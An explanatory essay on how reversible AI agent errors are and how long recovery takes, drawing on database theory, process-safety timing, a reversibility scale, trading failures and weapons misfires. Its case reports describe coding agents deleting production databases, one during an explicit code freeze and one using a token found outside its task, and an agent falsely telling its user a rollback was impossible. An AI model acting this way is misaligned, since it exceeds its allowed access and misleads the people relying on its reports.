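# Reversibility and Recovery Time in Civilian and Military AI Agent Errors

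## What it means to undo an agent's error

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools by running code, editing files, calling online services and sending messages. People can correct some of an agent's mistakes completely, some only roughly and some not at all. An action is reversible if the person responsible for it actually has the means to remove its effects.

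In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software mainly for car rental firms. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered all the data, Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing both crew members instantly, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

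Reversibility and recovery time may explain why civilian agent errors have tended to look harmless, since people could undo them fairly quickly. A strike on the wrong target, a released message or an exposed operation usually cannot be undone. If this is the main difference between civilian and military agent errors, a military planner can learn rather little from a good civilian record, because it reflects the quality of the backups as much as the quality of the agents. But this explanation assumes that people did undo most of the civilian errors and that they mostly cannot undo the military ones, and either assumption could be false.

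The Patriot battery was not an agent in the sense above, because its software classified the aircraft by preset criteria and a human crew launched the missile. The case is evidence of how quickly a weapons error can become irreversible, but not of how language models fail.

### Restoring and compensating

An agent's error is an action whose effects the person responsible did not want and would not have approved. The tool the agent uses may still work correctly. Railway's system received a valid request to delete a storage volume and carried it out, as it would have for a script. The error was the agent's decision to delete the volume as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

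There are two ways to deal with the effects of an agent's error. *Restoration* returns a system to its exact earlier state, for example from a backup. Restoring software or data to a saved earlier version is called a *rollback*. *Compensation* makes up for an effect that nobody can remove, for example with a refund or a correction.

This distinction is much older than AI agents. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes database transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or leave no trace, and sorts the operations by what happens when a transaction fails. Work on temporary files doesn't need to be undone. Ordinary changes to records can and must be undone. What Gray called "real" actions cannot be undone, and his examples involve cash dispensers and airplane wings. Once a transaction has gone through, only a further transaction can alter its effects, so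 an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Gray noted that bookkeepers had worked this way for centuries, marking a mistake and adding a compensating entry instead of altering the books. He illustrated the limits of undoing with Theseus, who could reverse his walk into the Labyrinth by following his string back out but could not reverse the killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's colleague Bruce Lindsay used a missile to explain real actions. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, he wrote that the compensation for firing one could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". He was joking, but compensation can indeed correct the accounts and still leave the target destroyed. Gray gave a different answer in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), saying that to abort a missile launch, you destroy the missile. That works only while the missile is still in the air,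 so whether anyone can stop an error depends on when they try.

### Two clocks

*Recovery time* runs from the error to the end of its repair, including the time people take to notice that anything is wrong. It can be long even when everything is restored. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in about nine seconds, and the company spent 30 hours in disorder, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The data loss was reversible, but the company could not recover those 30 hours, so any full account of the error has to count them as harm.

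*Time to harm* runs from the error to the moment after which nobody can prevent its harm. Engineers who build safety systems for industrial plants have long used a similar measure called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the engineering users' association EEMUA, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508: the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system has to respond within that period even under the worst conditions. The two measures can differ because a hazardous event does not always hurt anyone. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, which covers a related standard, explains that harm depends on whether people are exposed and whether they can still escape.

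The consequences of an error depend largely on whether people can notice it and finish the repair before it causes harm. If they can, they lose some effort and little else. If the harm comes first, the quality of the backups makes no difference.

The time available to correct an agent's error depends on when the error is taken to begin. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the error began when the system misidentified the aircraft, a person had roughly that minute to intervene. If it began with the launch, the only time left was the missile's flight. Measuring civilian errors from the agent's first wrong step and military errors from the launch would therefore make the gap between them look larger than it is.

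### The agent's memory and the outside world

Many agent products have a button that returns the agent to an earlier point in its work, but the button often restores less than the user expects.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide the state of an agent's work into two layers. The *epistemic state* is the agent's context, the text a language model works from, which includes its instructions, findings and conclusions so far. The operator holds this text and can always roll it back by cutting it off at an earlier point. The *world state* consists of the changes the agent's actions have made outside its context. An operator can roll these back only in part, depending on the action, because they can affect things the operator doesn't control, such as other people's inboxes, bank accounts and airspace.

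Zhai and colleagues exclude the time and computation already spent from both layers, because no decision can recover them. This is reasonable for their problem, in which a user changes her mind while the agent is working. It suits military cases badly, because the time already spent often determines whether anybody can still intervene.

Resetting only the memory can make matters worse. An agent that has paid an invoice and then loses its record of the payment may well pay again. Designers have started to plan for this. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate desktop applications, in which a rollback opens a dialog that previews the steps it would restore or replay, marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically, and locks the irreversible ones. The stated purpose is to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". *When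 Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that people should describe an undo by its consequences, not by the command. For example, reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release that already included it.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

The most explicit account of when restoration is possible comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore. They assess each action from the position of a *principal*, the actor whose authority and recovery tools are in question. Exact restoration has three requirements:

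1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the principal can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted upon the changed state.

An audit log may not be enough to undo an agent's error. It shows what the record used to contain, but the person reading the log may have no right to change the record, and a stranger may already have read the wrong version.

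The PocketOS deletion fails the second requirement. A copy of the data existed in the offsite backups that Railway keeps in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, but PocketOS needed Railway to restore it. Abdelwahab notes that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately and users could not undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

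A second Railway customer ran into the first requirement. In docrocket-mad's forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer had lost a live business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database and asked for the rescue that PocketOS had received. Nothing in the posts indicates that an agent was involved. Although the two losses would have looked much alike to the businesses concerned, the customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, not a valid command that emptied a database on an intact one, and that Railway could not roll the database back without the customer's own backups. The customer then set out to reconstruct the data from the database's internal logs.

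The third requirement is the hardest to meet in military work, because an adversary is watching on purpose, whereas outsiders ignore most civilian data. If an agent sends a unit to the wrong place, the unit can march back, but the enemy still knows that it was there. Waghmare and Sufi use the word *disclosure* for cases where content reaches outsiders, and they say plainly that no backup undoes it. Deleting the original doesn't undo it either, because outsiders have already read the content.

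Meeting the requirements is not always enough. Waghmare and Sufi found in their recovery tests that restoring a file to its earlier state can erase work a colleague has done on it since.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to build a scale of five classes, R0 to R4. The definitions below follow theirs. They developed the scale for everyday software tools, so the military examples extend the definitions beyond their original use.

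| Class | Definition | Civilian example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside, within a declared boundary | Reading a file | Searching stored drone footage |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Editing a private document with a saved copy | Moving a marker on a planning map with version history, before anyone acts on it |
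| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Booking the wrong ticket and cancelling it for a fee | Ordering the wrong spare parts, which the supplier takes back for a fixed charge |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Locking an employee out of an account that only an administrator can reopen | Driving an unmanned vehicle into a ditch, from which a crew must haul it |
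| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for | Publishing customers' private records | Shooting down a friendly aircraft |

An action takes the highest class that applies to any of its effects, and an action that the system does not recognise counts as R4. Under the suggested policy, the agent acts freely at R0, acts and then notifies at R1, and asks at R2 unless it has a budget approved in advance. At R3 it asks every time, and it never takes an R4 action on its own initiative, though a person may explicitly authorise one.

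By these definitions the PocketOS deletion belongs in R3, even though all the data was recovered, because the principal needed outside help. The same deletion made through the dashboard would have been R1 for 48 hours and in a worse class after that. An action's class can therefore change with time alone, which a single label doesn't show. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this with an optional field for the length of the undo window.

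R0 needs care when applied to military agents. Searching an archive changes nothing, but switching on a radar sends out a signal that an enemy can detect. A civilian software agent can also reveal information while gathering it, because the address of a web page it fetches can contain private data it has read.

R3 is the loosest of the five. It covers errors fixed by a phone call to an administrator and errors that take a month of salvage, so knowing that an error is R3 gives almost no idea of its recovery time. Waghmare and Sufi concede that R3 combines recovery that needs a human with a blanket treatment of access and availability.

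Sources also disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai and colleagues, who use a similar scale, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Each side seems right about a different kind of mistake. If an email quotes the wrong price, a correction repairs most of the damage by replacing the reader's false belief with a true one, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's medical history. The stricter rule makes sense for software that must decide, before sending, whether to stop and ask, but using its labels to count irreversible errors will produce too high a count.

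The labels are also less firm than the scale suggests. When Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with only about half of them, and most of his changes moved a tool to a higher class. The two authors attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe an action and who can carry out the recovery. Both depend on the organisation and its surroundings, so they cannot be determined from a tool's name.

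### Reversible does not mean harmless

Reversibility and severity are separate questions, and Waghmare and Sufi insist that neither replaces the other. If a bank's agent takes a month's wages from the wrong customer, the bank can refund every penny, but the customer may already have missed the rent. An email with a spelling mistake that an agent sends to a client is permanent, R4 on the strict reading, but the mistake doesn't matter. A shell fired by mistake into an empty hillside is just as permanent and matters almost as little.

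Two shootdowns over Kuwait show that errors in the same reversibility class can do different amounts of harm. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, during fighting with Iran. Neither those aircraft nor the Tornado shot down in 2003 could be restored, but all six F-15E crew members ejected safely, while the Tornado's two crew members died without a chance to eject.

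Military errors tend to be both harder to reverse and more severe than civilian ones, so comparing the two groups cannot show which property accounts for the difference in harm. The loss of a car rental database, for example, may look harmless because somebody restored the data or because the data was not very important. Cases that break the pattern, such as a permanent civilian loss or a military mistake that somebody caught in time, can separate these explanations.

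## Theory: why irreversible errors cost more and teach less

A short formula separates the effect of repair from the effect of low stakes. It gives the loss that an operator should expect, on average, each time an agent does a task:

Expected loss = *p* × *L* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*]

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error in the task, *L* is the loss if nobody repairs the error, *r* is the share of errors that people repair, and *s* is the share of the loss that remains after a repair. A repaired error causes a loss of only *s* × *L*, such as the 30 hours of disorder at PocketOS. The square brackets average the repaired and unrepaired cases.

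Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its tasks (*p* = 0.01) and an unrepaired error causes a loss of 100 units (*L* = 100). People repair 90% of errors (*r* = 0.9), and a repaired error still causes 5% of the original loss. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 100 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145 units per task. If no errors can be repaired (*r* = 0), the expected loss rises to 1 unit per task, about seven times as much, even though the agent makes the same errors just as often.

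*p* and *L* cancel out, so the factor of seven does not depend on either. An observer who sees only the losses therefore cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one with good backups. If she divides the loss of 0.145 by 100 without accounting for repairs, she will conclude that the agent errs in 0.145% of its tasks, when the true figure is 1%.

*L* would probably be higher in military work too. If an unrepaired error there causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the expected loss is 10 units per task, 69 times the starting figure. Severity accounts for a factor of ten and the missing repairs for a factor of about seven. The numbers are invented, but the two factors multiply whatever their size, so separating them requires an estimate of *r*.

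In the starting case, one error in ten goes unrepaired, and these errors account for 0.1 of the expected loss of 0.145. Halving the number of failed repairs reduces the expected loss to 0.0975, while halving the loss that remains after a successful repair reduces it only to 0.1225.

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that people are as likely to repair a large error as a small one. If they repair mostly small errors, the average cost can stay high even when the repair rate is high. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 90 cost 10 units each and 10 cost 910 units each, so the average before repair is still 100. If people repair all the small errors and none of the large ones, *r* is still 0.9 and *s* is still 0.05, but the average error costs about 91 units instead of the 14.5 the formula predicts.

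### The time condition

A repair prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time to harm

The left side is the recovery time. A team that needs 20 minutes to notice an agent's error, 10 minutes to decide what to do and 30 minutes to restore the data has a recovery time of one hour. If the harm occurs after eight hours, the team has plenty of time. If it occurs after 45 minutes, the team is 15 minutes late, but a backup system that restored the data in 10 minutes would prevent the harm. If it occurs after one minute, even instant restoration would be too late, because the team takes 20 minutes to notice the error.

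*r* is the share of errors that somebody has the means to repair and repairs in time, so it depends on the whole arrangement around an agent as well as on the agent itself. The same agent with the same backups might have an *r* of 0.9 on a weekday afternoon and close to zero on a Sunday night, when nobody is watching.

Many losses also build up gradually. In those cases a slow repair still helps, but *s* rises with every minute of delay.

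### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave an influential account of why some systems leave people much less time than others. He called a system *tightly coupled* if its parts affect one another quickly and with little slack. In such a system, the process cannot wait while people think, the steps must follow a fixed order, and operators can rarely substitute one thing for another. Any buffers must be designed in. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay, and people can often improvise remedies that the designers had not planned.

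Perrow's other dimension was complexity, meaning that parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. He argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. In terms of the time condition, complexity lengthens the time to notice and decide, and tight coupling shortens the time to harm.

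Designers can loosen the coupling between an error and its harm. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion increases the time to harm from zero to two days, though it doesn't make agents more careful.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied Perrow's argument to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He compared semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets themselves. If a semi-autonomous weapon malfunctions, it may hit the wrong target, but the operator can then notice the problem and stop firing. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody regains control or the ammunition runs out. Scharre is concerned with how much damage a system could do before a person corrects it.

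The operator in Scharre's argument reduces *L* by limiting the number of strikes that one fault can cause, but doesn't change *r*, because neither kind of weapon can take back a strike. If a weapon attacks once a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and shut it down, the fault causes about ten wrong strikes. If a person approves each attack, the same fault may cause only one. Human control can therefore make military errors much less harmful even where it makes none of them reversible.

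This kind of slack takes time, however, and crews defending against incoming missiles may have too little to examine each target carefully. That is a large part of why militaries automated missile defence. Having a person involved does not guarantee slack either, because the person needs enough time and information to use it. The Patriot crew in 2003 launched their missile themselves, after about a minute.

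### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Automated trading is fast, like missile defence, but the stock market has an authority that can cancel trades afterwards. Two trading failures that predate language-model agents show how much the ability to reverse an error depends on that authority's rules.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Mary Schapiro, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. and regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. She also described a case of tight coupling, in which an order for one share on one market could now "ricochet" to other markets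 and set off automated trades in other shares within milliseconds.

Some shares briefly sold for a cent. Market makers had entered token bids that they never expected anyone to accept, and once the real bids ran out, automated sell orders went through at the token price. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped such trades.

At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the exchange's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price then rebounded, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, and the SEC. This does not prove that the pause caused the rebound, but five seconds was evidently long enough for other traders' systems to resume bidding.

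As the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. That was fewer than three in every thousand of the roughly 7.3 million trades made in those 20 minutes. The market's own rebound, rather than the cancellations, undid most of the fall. An investor who had panicked and sold at half price got nothing back, because a 50% drop did not meet the 60% threshold.

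The exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold on the day, by a process that traders could not follow. The SEC wanted less improvisation, and in September its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) set a fixed threshold of 30% for most events involving 20 or more securities. The order kept a requirement that exchanges generally act within 30 minutes of detecting an error. It also limited the special allowance for system malfunctions to the exchanges' own systems, so a trading firm could not invoke it for a fault in its own software. The asset manager Wellington had argued that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and that the SEC should look for ways to prevent erroneous trades. Knight Capital had asked for a "principles-based approach" in place of numerical thresholds.

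Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to a technician who had not copied new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

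So the server kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had more than those 45 minutes to act. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss entirely. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool could not stop the orders, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

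While the router was still trading, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to repeat the eighth server's error. In the formula, *s* is usually assumed to be between 0 and 1, but a bad repair can push it above 1.

Few of Knight's trades were cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. NPR reported that the exchange's notice covered trades at least 30% away from the day's opening price. Knight's software had mostly traded at prices that looked fairly normal, so most of its trades stood. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), by the advocacy group Better Markets, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Knight wanted more cancellations and the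 SEC refused. Knight survived by raising $400 million from investors. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the crisis would otherwise have threatened its ability to continue operating.

The exchanges had records of Knight's 4 million trades, just as they had for the 20,761 trades they cancelled in 2010. Cancelling Knight's trades was difficult because other people had taken the other side in good faith and at believable prices, and much of the loss would have moved to them. The Knight case also fails one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for restoration, because Knight could not reverse the trades without someone else's consent.

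In a market, *r* thus depends partly on policy. Regulators could have raised it by making other traders bear more of the cost, but no rule could raise it for a missile that has hit its target.

### The value of waiting

An operator who cannot count on repair can still postpone the action. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explain the value of postponing. Arrow and Fisher considered natural land that a developer could build on now or later but could not return to its original state. They and Henry concluded that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step than the average outcome alone would justify, even if they do not mind taking risks. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect".

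Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old archive. Deletion saves 10 units of storage cost in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that the company will need the archive, perhaps for a lawsuit, in which case having deleted it costs 50 units. The company will find out whether it needs the archive just before the second period begins.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
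| Keep the archive for good | nothing saved, nothing lost | 0 |
| Delete it now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Wait, then delete it only if nobody needs it | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Delete it now, with a backup that costs 5 to restore | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 18.5 |

Waiting is worth 7 because the company can act on what it learns. If it learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would be worth nothing, since deleting in the second period would then save 10 and cost 15 on average. Economists call the difference the *quasi-option value*, and the company loses it by deleting now. A manager who compares only the first two rows will delete the archive because she overlooks the option to wait.

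The last row shows why civilian agents can reasonably act so fast. With a cheap backup, the company should delete the archive at once, because it can still restore the archive later. Without the backup, the best policy is to wait, even though the agent and the archive are the same.

Acting immediately can be the right choice even without a backup. If deletion saved more than 12 units in the first period instead of 10, the company should delete the archive at once. A military commander often faces a harder version of this problem, because both choices can be irreversible. The vehicle on the screen may be an ambulance that a strike would destroy or a missile launcher that would fire while the commander waits, and neither outcome can be undone. Either choice can therefore eliminate option value, and the right one depends on how much the commander can expect to learn in the time available.

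### Learning from errors

The archive example assumes that information arrives while the company waits. But people can often find out how an agent behaves only by letting it act, so they learn little by waiting. They have to learn by trial and error, which works only if they and their organisation can survive the errors.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) centers on this problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised accepting that decisions will be wrong and preferring those whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and at little cost. His criterion combines *r*, *s* and recovery time, and most civilian software does well on it.

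The formula gives a rough idea of how much irreversibility slows learning. Suppose an operator can accept a total loss of 100 units while finding out how reliable an agent is. At 0.145 units per task, losses reach this limit after about 690 tasks, during which the agent makes about seven errors for the engineers to study. Without repairs, losses reach the limit after about 100 tasks and one error.

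The operator who cannot repair errors also needs more evidence that its agent is reliable. A common statistical rule is that after *n* tasks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that an agent errs less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 error-free tasks. An agent whose errors nobody can repair would have to err in no more than 0.145% of tasks to keep expected losses as low as those of the agent with backups, and supporting that claim takes about 2,070 error-free tasks.

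These calculations assume that people learn about the same amount from every error, which is doubtful. Organisations investigate disasters far more thoroughly than glitches. The UK Ministry of Defence examined the loss of the Tornado in detail because two men had died, and it might well have looked less closely at a Patriot battery that misidentified an aircraft but held its fire. People can learn more from one irreversible error than from a dozen repaired ones. But such errors are still a terrible way to collect data, and they cannot supply the many trials needed to estimate a low error rate.

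The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) against people who, given the stakes, would allow no trial without a prior guarantee against serious error. People usually learn how things turn out by trying them, he reasoned, so if they may act only when they already know the outcome, they can do nothing. He added that refusing a trial also harms people, because existing hazards go on hurting those whom a new technology might have protected. These harms attract less attention because nobody did anything new to cause them. He preferred many small, varied trials, along with resilience, his term for the capacity to recover from whatever goes wrong.

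Wildavsky was replying in part to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued in *No Moral Nukes* (1980) that trial and error is suitable only when people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them promptly. Goodin thought nuclear power met neither condition.

Wildavsky seems right that a general demand for trials without error defeats itself, and his point about existing hazards applies to weapons too, since human crews also shoot down friendly aircraft. But his remedy depends on keeping trials small enough to recover from, so he concedes much of what Goodin wanted. An ordinary working day can serve as the trial for an agent that reconciles invoices, whereas weapons testers have to make the trial survivable artificially, for example with simulated targets, and then ask whether the results still hold in combat.

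Surviving an error does not guarantee learning the right lesson from it either. People may take a near miss as evidence that they are safe, or they may heed the warning but respond too narrowly. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to produce automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, less than a sixtieth of its loss when the router failed. This was the kind of survivable error that Collingridge and Wildavsky hoped for. Knight restricted that one system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight never considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

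## Case reports: which civilian agent errors were undone, and by whom

Knight's failures came from conventional software. The best-known errors by language-model agents are mostly deletions, and in three widely reported cases, at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the owners got their data back. These cases are probably the main reason civilian agent errors look easy to undo. The people involved published their own accounts of who made each repair, how long it took and how close it came to failing.

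### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application there and posting about his progress. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the subscription software business. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

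After eight days Lemkin was still fairly positive, despite complaining about made-up data and changes he had not asked for. He had also ordered a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his explicit permission. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted his database anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported that the agent itself put the loss at records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

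The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later posted that he had tried one and it had worked. Replit's introductory documentation already described a feature for returning an application, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had backups and a "one-click restore".

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion was probably R1, because Lemkin could restore the data himself. Recovery took longer because he believed the agent. A language model can answer confidently about its tools without checking them, and this one apparently had not checked. If Lemkin had given up, he would have lost the data permanently, even though Replit's servers still held a working copy. The lesson is to try the repair rather than ask the agent whether it will work.

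However, a rollback on Replit discards every change made across the whole development environment after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Someone who notices a deletion after another week of work has to choose between recovering the lost data and keeping that week's work.

The Stack doubted that "production", the usual word for the live system a business depends on, suited a project that Lemkin was quickly building to test Replit. If that is right, the error looked harmless partly because he could undo it and partly because little was at stake. Masad, however, called the deletion "unacceptable", and his team worked through the weekend to start separating the databases agents use during development from live ones. That should make such deletions rarer, but it doesn't speed up recovery.

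### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and related subjects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he recounts how an agent deleted all the homework, projects and leaderboard entries on its course platform one evening, two and a half years' worth.

The platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written plan. A *state file* lists what Terraform has built, and if the file is missing, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet.

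Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project to AWS, and he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do it. The agent advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. By his account, the night went as follows:

- **About 10 p.m., 26 February.** The agent runs Terraform, which starts to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev sees a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancels the command, but some duplicates already exist.
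- **Between 10 and 11 p.m.** He asks the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it works, he copies over an archive from the old computer that contains the missing state file. The agent unpacks the archive and replaces the current state file with the old one, which lists the real platform. He doesn't notice.
- **About 11 p.m.** The agent announces that it will delete the resources through Terraform because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounds logical to Grigorev, so he lets it. The command deletes the database, the network and the servers. He looks at the course platform and finds that it is down.
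- **About midnight.** He can't find any snapshots, the automatic copies that AWS made every night, because the command had deleted them too. He opens a support ticket, then pays for a higher level of support to get an answer within an hour.
- **About 12:30 a.m., 27 February.** AWS finds a snapshot on its side that Grigorev's own account does not show.
- **Between 1 and 2 a.m.** A support engineer tries to recover it during a phone call and then passes the problem to an internal team.
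- **About 10 p.m.** AWS finishes restoring the snapshot. One table alone contains 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself more broadly, for letting the agent plan and execute the changes and for never fully testing whether he could restore a backup. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, and said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this made the episode a bit embarrassing.

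If the error began when Terraform started to build duplicates, Grigorev had about an hour to prevent the loss, and he used part of it. If it began with the command that deleted everything, he had almost no time. The agent announced that command in advance and gave a plausible reason for it, and Grigorev did not object because he still believed it could delete only the duplicates.

The course platform was offline for almost a day, and Grigorev's AWS bill rose by about 10%. If AWS restored the snapshot it made at 2 a.m. on 26 February, everything students submitted in the following 21 hours would be missing, though Grigorev mentions no such gap.

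While he waited, Grigorev was working out how to rescue the course then in progress. He had no plan for the older courses, and their records would have been permanently lost if the data had not been recovered.

Grigorev has since set up AWS to build a fresh copy of the database from the previous backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system runs a simple query to check that the copy works, then keeps it on standby. After another deletion he could switch to the copy himself, although he would lose any data added since the backup. The agent no longer runs Terraform. It may propose a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands himself.

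### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and decided to deal with this by deleting a storage volume. It then searched for an access token, a digital key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to manage web addresses and had no idea it could also delete the company's data.

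The two sides largely agree on this point. Abdelwahab, of the hosting provider Railway, confirms that the token gave the widest access possible and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the instructions it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Lemkin's agent also sounded plausible when it wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

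Crane noticed the loss almost at once and within ten minutes had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive on X. But Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too. PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could use, which was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental firms to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing his newest customers, but the restored database did not contain their accounts. He expected this to take weeks to sort out.

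The recovery took about three days, longer than the 30-hour disruption described in press reports, including Leib's. The 30-hour figure comes from Crane's own article and is how long he had been waiting when he wrote it. At that time, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He announced on 27 April that Railway had the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

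The recovered data came from Railway's offsite disaster backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. This may partly explain why Railway took so long to answer Crane, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so.

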